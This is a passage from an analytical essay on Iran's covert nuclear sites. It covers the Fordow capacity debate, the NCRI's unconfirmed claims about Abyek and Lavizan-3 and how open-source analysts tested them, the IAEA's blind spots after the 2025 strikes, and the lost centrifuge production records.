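At the September briefing, an American official said that Fordow was the right size for "a bomb or two a year". Salehi called it "a small version of Natanz" that would keep enrichment going after an attack. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka, of the Federation of American Scientists, argued that Fordow was poorly sized for both reactor fuel and weapons.

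The answer depends first on how much enrichment work, measured in separative work units (SWU), an IR-1 centrifuge does in a year. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.4 to 3 SWU. Oelrich and Barzashka instead calculated what the machines at Natanz had achieved. Between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, by the IAEA's calibrated measurements, the plant produced 814 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride and 9,080 kilograms of waste and other discharged gas. If the product was about 3.5 percent uranium-235 and the waste 0.46 percent, the standard formula gives roughly 1,800 SWU. Inspectors counted between 3,936 and 4,920 machines running at different times in 2009. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* gives the result as 0.44 SWU per machine per year.

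At that rate, Fordow's 3,000 machines would provide 1,320 SWU a year, while a large power reactor of about 1,000 megawatts needs roughly 140,000. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) assumes 16 kilograms of HEU per bomb, which takes about 3,200 SWU starting from natural uranium but only 840 starting from 3.5 percent LEU. The table applies these figures to four possible rates.

| SWU per machine per year | Whole plant, SWU per year | One year's reactor fuel | One bomb from natural uranium | One bomb from LEU |
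|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (Natanz in 2009, by Oelrich and Barzashka's estimate) | 1,320 | 106 years | 2.4 years | 7.6 months |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 47 years | 13 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.5 | 4,500 | 31 years | 8.5 months | 2.2 months |
| 2.0 (Iran Watch's estimate of the machine's capacity) | 6,000 | 23 years | 6.4 months | 1.7 months |

Fordow could not have been a useful supplier of reactor fuel at any plausible enrichment rate. It would also have been a poor backup for Natanz if the aim was to fuel power stations.

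The weapons figures depend more on the assumptions. Oelrich and Barzashka, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, estimate that producing enough uranium for a weapon would take over 3.4 years from natural uranium and about a year from LEU. Their times are longer than those in the top row because they use the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon. Barzashka defends this figure by arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly require a test.

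In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment*, Albright and Brannan (2009) thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU was reasonable for new cascades at Fordow. They also assumed that Iran would leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which uses more natural uranium but cuts the work to about 150 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade product. On those assumptions, the plant could make 20 to 30 kilograms a year from natural uranium, enough for one bomb and perhaps two.

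They had two main objections to the 0.44 figure. They argued that some of the centrifuges the IAEA counted as running were probably idle or broken, so the working ones were performing better than the average. They noted that daily output in 2009 held steady while the number of machines fell by a fifth. *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (Albright and Brannan 2009) added that Iran was learning from Natanz and would expect more from its centrifuges by 2011.

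Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, replied that the steady output figures came from Iran's logbooks, which overstated production. The IAEA's measurements showed performance rising only from 0.43 to 0.49 SWU during the year. Their argument was stronger because their data were public and anyone could repeat the calculation.

But even an accurate estimate of how Natanz ran in 2009 is a poor guide to what Fordow was for. The full-scale plant at Natanz began operating only in February 2007, so whoever chose 3,000 machines in 2006 or 2007 had almost no production record to go on. Barzashka's argument that Iran planned Fordow around actual performance rather than desired results therefore seems unlikely to hold for the original design. Iran's stated goal was close to 1.5 SWU per machine, and at that rate the American official's "bomb or two a year"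 is about right.

The two sides also disagreed about how Iran could have used the plant. Oelrich and Barzashka pointed out that secret production from natural uranium would need a secret supply of uranium hexafluoride, because inspectors were watching the conversion plant at Esfahan. Taking LEU from Natanz would be faster, but inspectors would notice. Iran would then need to hurry, and the much larger halls at Natanz would finish the enrichment sooner. Albright and Brannan answered that Iran would expect discovery and plan for it. Natanz would probably not survive an air attack, while a plant deep in a mountain might, especially if nobody knew it was there.

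Oelrich and Barzashka concluded that Fordow made most sense as one of several similar plants. On 29 November 2009, two days after the Board's resolution, Iran announced that it would build ten more. Barzashka complained in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* that Western commentators had dismissed this as bravado and then treated it as an alarming discovery a few months later. She and Oelrich did not think the plan cleared Iran of wanting a weapons option. Reserve plants could deter an attack on Natanz only by preserving what the attacker wanted to destroy, the ability to make bomb material. Even a purely defensive reserve would need the capacity of a small weapons plant, so Fordow's size does not show whether it was built as a reserve or for weapons. Oelrich wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* that it was "getting harder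 and harder" to give Iran the benefit of the doubt.

### The pipes in the second hall

How engineers connect centrifuges is better evidence of a plant's purpose than how many they install. Albright and colleagues report that in October 2009 inspectors found two halls, or two separate parts of one hall. In one, the piping suited Iran's declared plan to make low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were removing all the cascade pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the system. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the uranium containers. When inspectors returned two weeks later, the pipes were gone.

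Several inspectors suspected that Iran was removing evidence. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. A hall meant for enriching from 20 to 90 percent would therefore need only a small feed area, which Iran would have to enlarge to fit the big tanks used for natural uranium. The instruments and other equipment also seemed to suit a smaller flow of gas than low-enriched uranium production needs. Some inspectors concluded that the first hall would have enriched uranium to 20 percent and the second from 20 to 90 percent.

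This is the most specific evidence that Fordow was still a weapons plant in 2009, but Albright and colleagues do not name the inspectors. In its public report on the October visit, the IAEA did not mention any stripping of pipes. It wrote that the cascade piping was in place and that the plant matched Iran's design information, and it scheduled the next visit for the end of November, about a month later. The agency may have left its inspectors' suspicions out of a public document, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

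A drawing reportedly from 2007 shows LEU cascades planned for Fordow. Albright and colleagues acknowledge it but suggest that Iran may have prepared it as a cover story or had two designs. Either is possible, but if an LEU drawing can be treated as a cover story, it is hard to see what document could support Iran's version.

The Institute also had a view on policy. Albright and colleagues conclude that the plant has "no credible civilian nuclear justification" and criticise other countries for tolerating it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 deal, published a short version of the report as *Summary of Report* (2019). This is a reason to want the technical observations from the inspectors directly, though it doesn't make the observations wrong.

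Iran weakened its own case by giving the IAEA four different descriptions of Fordow's purpose between 2009 and early 2012. The first was for sixteen cascades enriching uranium to up to 5 percent. The second halved the number of cascades and added research on newer centrifuges. The third was for enrichment to 20 percent, and the fourth was for enrichment to both levels. These changes look more like a search for a use for a plant Iran already had than ordinary changes of plan.

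The Al Ghadir papers, if genuine, show that Fordow was originally meant to make weapons-grade uranium. One gives a planned output of 45 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride a year, which contains about 30 kilograms of uranium. The plant would have needed LEU as feed, and by 2009 Iran's only known source was Natanz, where inspectors measured the product and could have noticed a diversion. Albright and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that Iran might have bought LEU secretly abroad, or kept Fordow for a crisis in which it would seize the stock at Natanz and no longer care about being detected. Nobody has shown that Iran had a secret supply, so the crisis explanation is more likely.

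## Alleged secret sites that were not confirmed

In August 2010, nine months after announcing plans for ten more enrichment plants, Iran said it had chosen sites for several of them and would soon start building one. On 9 September, the NCRI's allies said at a press conference in Washington that they had found a secret plant already nearing completion. Alireza Jafarzadeh, who had announced Natanz in 2002, was one of the speakers.

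### The tunnels near Abyek

The alleged site was in the mountains between the towns of Abyek and Qazvin, about 120 kilometres west of Tehran. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Iran Building Secret Nuclear Enrichment Site* (2010) claimed that military personnel had begun work there in 2005 under the code name 311, and that the plant was 85 percent complete. It described an entrance tunnel nearly 200 metres long leading to three halls, each 200 metres long and 16 to 20 metres wide, with room for several thousand centrifuges. The council showed satellite pictures of tunnel entrances and said that sources inside Iran had told it what the halls were for.

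The numbers were plausible, since halls of that size would cover roughly 10,000 to 12,000 square metres and Albright and Hinderstein had allowed about one square metre per centrifuge at Natanz. But the same halls could also hold many rockets. Jafarzadeh's technical case was weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian uranium enrichment site revealed* reported his claim that a plant needs 80 metres of mountain above it to block detection of its radioactive emissions, but a centrifuge plant leaks too little to need such cover.

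An American official replied that the government had known about the tunnels "for years" and that there was "no reason at this point to think it's nuclear", according to Fox News' *Opposition Group Claims Iran Secretly Developing Major Nuclear Enrichment Site*. The speakers themselves said they had no evidence that centrifuges had arrived. UPI (2010) reported that a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation called the allegations baseless rumours.

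The Institute for Science and International Security's *ISIS Analysis of New Covert Uranium Enrichment Plant Construction Claims* (2010), published the same day, concluded that nobody could determine whether the tunnels were for enrichment. Iran always had many tunnels under construction, and only the anonymous sources linked these to centrifuges.

The American official's qualification "at this point" mattered because the Abyek tunnels could have been non-nuclear in 2010 and become an enrichment plant later. In *Finding Iran's Next Centrifuge Site* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Joshua Pollack pointed out that Iran had described the Fordow tunnel as general-purpose until Iran allocated it to the atomic energy organisation. Pollack also thought Iran was deliberately creating empty tunnel sites to confuse foreign intelligence services. In either case, an informant could honestly report a suspicious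 tunnel and be wrong about what was in it.

Almost four and a half years later, the Associated Press still described the claim as unsubstantiated (Lee (2015), *Kerry defends Iran negotiations before Congress*). This does not mean the claim was disproved. The tunnels were real, but outsiders had no way to check the NCRI's evidence for their purpose.

### An identity-card company in Tehran

The NCRI's announcement of 24 February 2015 was much easier to test because it included a company name, construction dates and a photograph. It came five weeks before negotiators' deadline for the outline of a nuclear deal. The group said that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 with advanced IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges, deep under a site in Tehran's north-eastern suburbs that it called Lavizan-3 (The Washington Times, 2015). Construction of the underground halls had supposedly lasted from 2004 to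 2008. The informants could not say how many centrifuges there were or how far they enriched the uranium, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran group's 'secret nuclear site'*.

The site officially belonged to Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards. David Albright, the Institute's president, told the Associated Press that it made no sense to pay for an underground complex to do research that Iran could hide in an ordinary laboratory or warehouse. Iran had hidden research this way at Kalaye Electric.

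Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, first checked satellite images. The NCRI's picture made the site easy to find. Google Earth had 30 images of it, seven of them from the years of the alleged construction, according to Lewis in *Overview*. The ground is flat, so builders could not have tunnelled in from a hillside as they did at Fordow. They would normally have used the cut-and-cover method, as at Natanz. Images from those years should have shown an open pit, a half-built hall, piles of earth or at least freshly disturbed soil.

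Lewis reports in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* that satellite images showed no significant construction at the alleged Lavizan-3 site. Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, checked separately and found that the ground above the supposed halls had been untouched since 2004 (*Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, 2015).

Seven images in about four years leave gaps of several months. Builders could have dug and filled a small pit between two images, but the scar would probably have lasted until the next one. They could also have mined the halls from a shaft hidden inside a building, though they would still have had to truck away the rock. Lewis accepts that the images "did not conclusively disprove" the claim.

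Neither he nor Baxter found an electrical substation, and Lewis saw no ventilation structures. Baxter also looked for delivery trucks and for patches of snow melted by escaping warm air, and found neither. These absences are weaker evidence than the missing pit. A small centrifuge plant needs so little power that an ordinary industrial site could run one without a large substation. Baxter saw no vehicles at all in more than a dozen images, although people certainly drove there, so the images could have missed delivery trucks as well.

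The NCRI described four narrow halls joined by a single passage along one end. Lewis's team compared this layout with three-dimensional models that Tamara Patton had built from photographs of known centrifuge plants. In *Computer Aided Modeling*, Lewis argues that the halls lacked space for the control systems and for the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and withdraws it. Narrow halls alone would not rule out a plant, since the Al Ghadir drawings of Fordow show one only 13 metres wide. The lack of support space is a better objection, but it depends on the accuracy of the NCRI's drawing, and an informant might have drawn a real site badly.

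### The photograph of the door

The NCRI's only physical evidence was a picture of a heavy door, labelled as a radiation-shielding door in an underground hall at Lavizan-3. The group said it was lined with lead. A lead lining would be odd, because uranium gives off mainly alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper will stop, and the doors at Natanz are ordinary.

Outside analysts soon found the same picture on the website of GMP, an Iranian company that makes safes and vault doors. To show that it had not simply downloaded the image, the NCRI released a fuller copy, but this showed windows, which further weakened its claim. Lewis's team matched the surroundings in the picture to GMP's other publicity photographs and then to a warehouse outside Tehran. The data embedded in the file contained no location, but the encoding and software matched those of GMP's other pictures. In *Metadata*,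 Lewis calls this file match "far from definitive", and the windows are stronger evidence.

Ali Safavi, an NCRI official, repeated the group's defence in The National Interest's *A Response to Michael Rubin* (2021). He wrote that GMP was a state-affiliated enterprise, disguised as a private company, that specialised in blast-proof and radiation-resistant doors. Even if that is true, it does not explain how a door photographed in a room with windows could have been installed underground.

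### A visitor with a GPS recorder

Lewis's team also looked for somebody who had been inside the site. Volunteers for the free map OpenStreetMap record and upload their journeys, and one of them, whom Lewis calls SK, had uploaded four traces of trips to and from Matiran on consecutive days. (Lewis dates them to February 2013 in one place and to 2014 in another.) The NCRI had said that the site was in a restricted military zone with roadblocks, but Lewis writes in *Civil Data* that the time stamps showed SK sitting in traffic elsewhere in Tehran and then driving straight in.

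SK replied by email that Matiran made identity documents and had a steady stream of foreign contractors, and that none of his colleagues among them had noticed anything unusual. His social media profiles confirmed that he worked in the secure-document industry (Lewis, in *Social Media*). Conference records showed that Iran had also taken two international delegations to Matiran, in October 2011 and April 2013.

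SK saw only the rooms he was shown, so he could not rule out a locked basement. But his trips contradict the NCRI's account of the security, and it would be strange for a government hiding centrifuges to risk inviting foreign engineers to work upstairs.

Lewis writes that the evidence "overwhelmingly" showed the NCRI's story was not credible, but he concludes more mildly that the site "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility". Both statements are fair. The NCRI's account of a large underground plant built between 2004 and 2008 is almost certainly false, but photographs and GPS traces could not rule out that some room at Matiran had once held a centrifuge.

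Lewis also gives his team's work slightly too much credit for ending the affair. He writes that the story died almost as soon as he published the findings in *Foreign Policy*, and that the US government then said it did not believe the NCRI. But according to a USA Today report listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Daily News* (2015), the State Department had already cast doubt on the claim on 26 February, and Lewis's column was still forthcoming in March. On 25 February, Secretary of State John Kerry had told Congress that the site was on an American list of facilities but that "it has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility" (The Washington Times (2015)).

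### The claims of 2025

The NCRI made several more announcements in the months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025. On 31 January it said that Iran was using two sites to develop nuclear warheads for missiles with a range of 3,000 kilometres (Walker (2025), in *Iran Covertly Developing Nuclear Warheads to Be Placed on Missiles*). On 8 May Fox News published the NCRI's claim about a compound, supposedly code-named Rainbow, that covered nearly 2,500 acres in Semnan province, east of Tehran. The NCRI said that Iran was using the compound to extract tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a nuclear weapon.

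Iran says the compound is a chemical plant (Ynet, *Satellite images reveal suspected secret Iranian nuclear weapons facility*). Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that "Very Scary Satellite Images" appeared "like clockwork" before each round of talks with the United States (Iran International (2025), *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically motivated*). Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which is critical of the Iranian government, gave more useful reasons for caution. She said that experts such as Albright were not seeing signs of tritium work at the site, and that tritium also has civilian uses (Lappin (2025), *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks*).

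On 10 June the NCRI presented its recent claims as parts of a single weapons programme, the Kavir (Desert) Plan. Lopez (2025), who accepts the group's account, writes that the Israeli Air Force then heavily bombed the sites involved. The bombing does not confirm the nuclear claims, because by the NCRI's own account some of the sites did ballistic missile work, which would be reason enough for Israel to attack them. Nor does the bombing support the tritium claim, which had no independent support in May 2025.

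### How often the NCRI has been right

Assessments of the group's record differ widely. Frank Pabian, then an adviser at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told the New York Times that "they're right 90 percent of the time", as quoted by Safavi. The Institute wrote in 2010 that "so many of their assertions about secret sites" had proved unsubstantiated, exaggerated or wrong. Neither statement, as quoted, lists the claims it is based on.

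Pollack notes that the NCRI publicised Kalaye Electric as a centrifuge site in February 2003, a day or two before the IAEA asked Iran about it, so the group was probably the agency's source. He also mentions two alleged laser enrichment sites, from 2005 and 2006. In July 2013 the MEK announced a secret nuclear site at Damavand, but *Nooks and Crannies in Iran* (Hibbs, 2013) points out that the MEK identified no specific nuclear purpose for it. That November the NCRI pointed to a 600-metre tunnel at a military base, code-named 012 (International Business Times, *Iran About to Complete Secret Nuclear Facility, Claims Dissident Group*).

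| Announced | Alleged site | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Natanz, nuclear fuel production | Confirmed as a nuclear site, though for enrichment |
| 2002 | Arak, heavy water | Confirmed |
| 2003 | Kalaye Electric, centrifuge work | Confirmed |
| 2005 | Tunnels in many places, including near Qom | Partly borne out by Fordow |
| 2005 and 2006 | Two laser enrichment sites | Unconfirmed |
| 2010 | Abyek, centrifuge plant | Unconfirmed |
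| July 2013 | Damavand, purpose not stated | Unconfirmed |
| November 2013 | Tunnel 012, weapons-related work | Unconfirmed |
| 2015 | Lavizan-3, centrifuge plant | Contradicted by open-source evidence |
| 2025 | Rainbow, tritium | Unconfirmed |

The list is incomplete, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. All the fully confirmed claims on it come from the group's first announcements, in 2002 and 2003. Pabian's figure dates from soon after Fordow was exposed in 2009, before the group made most of its later claims.

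He may also have been counting different things. Safavi's list of successes is mostly companies, people and organisations, including a military nuclear body called SPND that the MEK named in 2011 and the United States sanctioned in 2014. An informant can learn a company's name or address far more easily than what is inside a tunnel. American officials already knew of the sites at Abyek and Matiran, which suggests that the NCRI's sources are reasonably good at noticing sensitive places, though they are much less reliable about what happens there.

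Hibbs suggested another reason for the mixed record, though he made clear that it was speculation. Western governments had identified about a dozen places where Iran might one day put a centrifuge plant, and he suspected that people connected to intelligence agencies were passing some of these locations to the MEK. Publishing a location would tell Iran that others knew about it and so spoil it as a hiding place. If he was right, some of the group's claims could have served this purpose without being true.

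Professional analysts have made similar mistakes. In 2009 a former IAEA official told the Associated Press that Syria was building a centrifuge plant, but the site was the textile factory that Pabian cites. Lewis's team matched it to online photographs of a factory that East Germany had built, and a German reporter later interviewed the engineer who had run the project. The Institute has admitted that it did not properly vet a claim by two of its analysts about Sanjarian, a site linked to Iran's old weapons programme (Institute for Science and International Security's *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*).

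### What a false alarm costs

North Korea provides the clearest example of the harm an unconfirmed allegation can do. In 1998 American satellites photographed a large underground project at Kumchang-ri, dug by the same unit that had built tunnels at the country's main nuclear centre. Some military intelligence analysts thought it might be a secret reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. Somebody leaked their suspicion to the New York Times before the intelligence agencies had reached a judgment. The Clinton administration ordered a review of its whole North Korea policy and negotiated for access to the site. When an American team finally got in, it found the site suitable for neither purpose. Lewis argues that the lost months mattered because the administration later ran out of time to conclude a missile agreement, which might have failed anyway.

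The IAEA has less time and money for such searches. Hans Blix, its head in 1992, said, "We cannot inspect every nook and cranny in a large country." The Institute thought in 2010 that the number of suspicious tunnels in Iran was "not unmanageable" and that the agency should ask to see a range of them, using special inspections if Iran refused. That would have been better than following up each press conference separately, but it depended on Iran opening military sites, and every visit that found nothing would have given Iran another argument against the next one. Lewis's method is useful here because it can rule out a bad claim with little effort, before inspectors request a visit.

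Unconfirmed claims also make it easy for a government to dismiss the group making them. When the MEK announced the Damavand site in 2013, Araghchi, then the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, said the group was so discredited that its story was "not worth a response", according to The Iran Primer's *Secret Nuclear Facility*. Twelve years later, as foreign minister, he was still dismissing the NCRI's claims. Sceptics can also be wrong. The NCRI's 2005 statement about tunnels near Qom "got little notice", the New York Times reported after Fordow was exposed, and some Western experts had thought it overstated.

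## Iran's unvisited sites since the strikes of 2025

When the NCRI made its claims about Abyek and Lavizan-3, IAEA inspectors were still regularly visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants. Those visits ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors. They have not been back to Natanz or Fordow. On 7 December 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that its leader had not authorised talks, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

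Two other places now cause more concern. One is an enrichment plant, probably in tunnels at Isfahan, that Iran announced just before the attack. The other is a tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz. Outsiders know that both exist, but not what either contains.

### Natanz and Fordow after the bombing

American aircraft dropped twelve of their heaviest non-nuclear bombs on Fordow and two on the main plant at Natanz. At Fordow they aimed at the ventilation shafts, the weak point of a hall reportedly at least 80 metres underground. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says this precision suggests that the attackers knew the layout well and may have had blueprints.

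Old photographs helped analysts judge the damage at Natanz. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso laid a picture of the bomb hole over one taken while the halls were under construction. The hole was directly above the hall that contained the centrifuges.

Pictures from November 2025 show that the plants at Natanz and Fordow were almost certainly not running. Natanz had lost its main and backup power, and Iran had scattered at least 19 of its cooling units around the site, presumably to protect them from another attack. Workers at Fordow had filled in the bomb holes, and soil still blocked the tunnel entrances.

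The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. The inference is reasonable, but no inspector has seen the halls, and disabled machines may be repairable. Iran Watch counted 3,930 advanced centrifuges that were installed but not operating just before the attack. Idle machines were less vulnerable to shock and sudden power loss, so Iran may be able to salvage some of them.

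The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Within days the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant on commercial satellite images. A ceasefire agreement in June lasted a few weeks, until fighting resumed on 7 July.

### The plant at Isfahan

Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant in June 2025 without giving details. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the bombing began, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA now lists the plant among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, but does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium.

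Albright and colleagues place the plant inside a mountain tunnel complex north of the main Isfahan nuclear site. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, also thinks this is likely. The argument is mostly circumstantial. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had said that the plant was near Isfahan, and the tunnels are the obvious protected place there.

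Iran gave another clue in February 2026, when it told the IAEA that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". If that is true, the plant is somewhere that Israel or the United States bombed. American cruise missiles hit the tunnel entrances, so the plant could be in the tunnels, but it could also be in one of the many surface buildings that were bombed. The IAEA offered to start by examining the plant's design at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, which would not have required a trip to Isfahan. By November the IAEA still did not know where the plant was.

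Images show that Iran rebuilt the tunnels' northern entrance in the months after the attack and added two thick barriers that would stop a missile from flying straight in. The entrance appeared to be open on 20 November 2025, and by February 2026 the IAEA was seeing regular vehicle traffic. Albright and colleagues conclude that the tunnels are the best candidate for holding something very valuable, such as the centrifuge plant, the stock of highly enriched uranium, or both.

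The uranium alone would explain the activity. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that in February the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in the tunnels. Iran had about 440 kilograms of the 60 percent material in all, which Grossi said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Any government would fortify a tunnel that held part of such a stock, with or without centrifuges beside it, so the traffic is very weak evidence about the plant.

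Iran's 2009 letter about Fordow did not give a location either, but three governments were already watching the site and briefed the IAEA within days. The IAEA's reports do not indicate that any government has told the agency where the Isfahan plant is.

### Pickaxe Mountain

In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, broke out in a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, still head of the atomic energy organisation, said Iran would build a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Construction began that year under Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometres south of the enrichment plants. The United States and Israel did not visibly attack the site in June 2025, and in September 2026 CSIS said it had still not been struck.

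CSIS studied six years of radar images of the site. A radar satellite sends out pulses and records how strongly the ground reflects them, by day or night and in any weather. Undisturbed desert looks dark, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. CSIS combined these images with optical ones at 10-metre resolution, which can show freshly exposed soil, and found three phases.

| Period | What the images show | How CSIS interprets it |
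|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Large changes, with much newly bare soil | Heavy construction, including roads |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, except in late 2025 | Consolidation |
| From January 2026 | Stronger radar reflections along every road at once, and less bare soil | Heavier use of the site, with little new digging |

Much sharper images from 9 July and 9 August 2026 support the last interpretation. They show that workers had laid new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances, and had flattened or removed heaps of excavated rock. Iran had probably finished most of the digging and started to fit out the interior. CSIS saw no similar change at Natanz itself.

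The long record also helps with an earlier disagreement about the pace of construction. In October 2025 Rodgers compared images from 30 June and 30 September and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction since the attack. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, looked at the same period and saw "neither an expansion of the site nor an acceleration of activity". CSIS's later analysis puts those months in the quieter second phase, though it still treats late 2025 as an exception. I think the Institute was closer to the truth, because an analyst can see what has changed from two images taken three months apart but needs a longer series to tell whether work has sped up.

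Israel reportedly told American intelligence agencies that Iran had moved centrifuges and centrifuge parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS says its images can neither confirm nor refute this. It doubts that Iran is enriching uranium there now, because construction is continuing, security inside the perimeter has not increased, and the only vehicles it saw were for construction. Those are good reasons to doubt that a plant is running, but they don't help much in judging whether centrifuges are stored in a tunnel, because a few trucks on an existing road would leave hardly any trace in this kind of data.

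President Donald Trump's remarks don't settle whether Iran has moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain. Asked about this in July, he said, "They may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary (2026), in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). On 26 November he said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" around the mountain but would "absolutely" hit it in any new attack (Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

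CSIS considers three purposes likely:

- Iran could be building the centrifuge assembly hall that it announced in 2020.
- It could be adding an enrichment plant, which might raise its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade.
- It could be moving in weapons-related work, such as the uranium metal production that the attacks destroyed at Isfahan.

All three would need tunnels, guards, ventilation and a modest power supply, so they could look much the same from above. The heaps of rock indicate roughly how much Iran has dug out, but CSIS points out that a tunnel produces the same amount of rock whether it runs up, down or level. Some analysts have still used the heaps to estimate that the halls are 80 to 100 metres deep. The Institute judged from the estimated size of the halls that an enrichment plant would fit, but that doesn't show that Iran plans to put one there.

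Iran also has a practical reason not to put a secret plant at Pickaxe, since so many people are watching the site. The Institute notes that any uranium or equipment Iran dug out of the rubble elsewhere would be exposed to attack on the way there.

Iran says no nuclear activity is taking place at the mountain. In September 2025 its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said, correctly, that satellite images could not show what was happening there, and called for IAEA inspectors to check. But his government has not let the inspectors in, and it has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information.

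That silence is hard to interpret. Iran's basic safeguards agreement does not require it to declare an assembly hall. Revised Code 3.1 would already require it to report an enrichment plant, but Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021. Iran may be silent because it has nothing to declare, or because it has a plant and does not accept that it has to report it yet.

An older tunnel complex nearby, built in 2007, may matter as much. Iran has never said what it is for, and covered its entrances with concrete slabs and soil after the June 2025 attack. The Institute suspects that Iran moved enriched uranium there from Natanz during the fighting, and an image from 18 June 2025 shows a truck leaving the area. One truck is weak evidence, but the covered entrances suggest that Iran has something there to protect.

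Analysts keep finding new tunnels. In November 2026 the Institute publicly identified a site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, with at least four active entrances. Visible work had begun there about a year earlier, in December 2025. The Institute said a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out". Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told *Newsweek* that it could be a missile base, since the location and entrances resemble others in Iran. It was similarly hard to tell what the Abyek site was for in 2010.

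### The missing centrifuge records

A hidden enrichment plant needs centrifuges, and years before the bombing the IAEA had lost track of how many Iran was making. The 2015 nuclear deal had let the agency put cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped sharing the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the equipment removed. Iran allowed a few cameras back in 2023, but the agency still could not see what they recorded, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

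Inspectors could still count the centrifuges Iran installed at its declared plants. According to an official cited in Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025), inspectors watched trucks deliver advanced centrifuges to Fordow in 2024 but had no idea where the machines had come from.

Iran Watch estimated the effect of even a small amount of extra centrifuge production. It subtracted the number of advanced centrifuges that Iran had installed or was installing in February 2021 from the number installed by May 2025, then assumed that Iran had made 10 percent more than the difference.

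| Model | February 2021 | May 2025 | Added | Extra 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 690 | 7,060 | 6,370 | 637 |
| IR-4 | 300 | 4,321 | 4,021 | 402 |
| IR-6 | 302 | 3,256 | 2,954 | 295 |
| Total | 1,292 | 14,637 | 13,345 | 1,334 |

The 10 percent is an illustrative assumption, and nobody outside Iran knows the real figure. At 5 percent there would be about 670 spare machines, and at 20 percent about 2,670, nearly as many as Iran planned for Fordow in 2009.

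The 1,334 machines would provide about 6,100 SWU a year at Iran Watch's assumed rates of 4 SWU for an IR-2m or IR-4 and 6.6 for an IR-6. Iran Watch estimates that turning 167 kilograms of 60 percent uranium into fuel for five bombs takes 560 SWU, which the machines could provide in about five weeks. This excludes the time needed to build the plant and assumes Iran could reach the uranium. The centrifuges would cover about the area of five tennis courts, at one square metre each, and need only about 270 kilowatts, at the rate Habib estimated for a small plant.

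Later inspections cannot fill this gap, because the number of hidden machines is what remains after two subtractions:

hidden = made − installed − spares and scrap shown to inspectors

If Iran opened a warehouse containing 1,334 spare centrifuges, inspectors could count and seal them, but they could not tell whether Iran had made 1,334 spares or twice as many, because they don't know how many centrifuges it has produced in total. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that its unbroken knowledge of centrifuge production "will not be possible to restore". A gap in the records of AI chips would cause the same problem.

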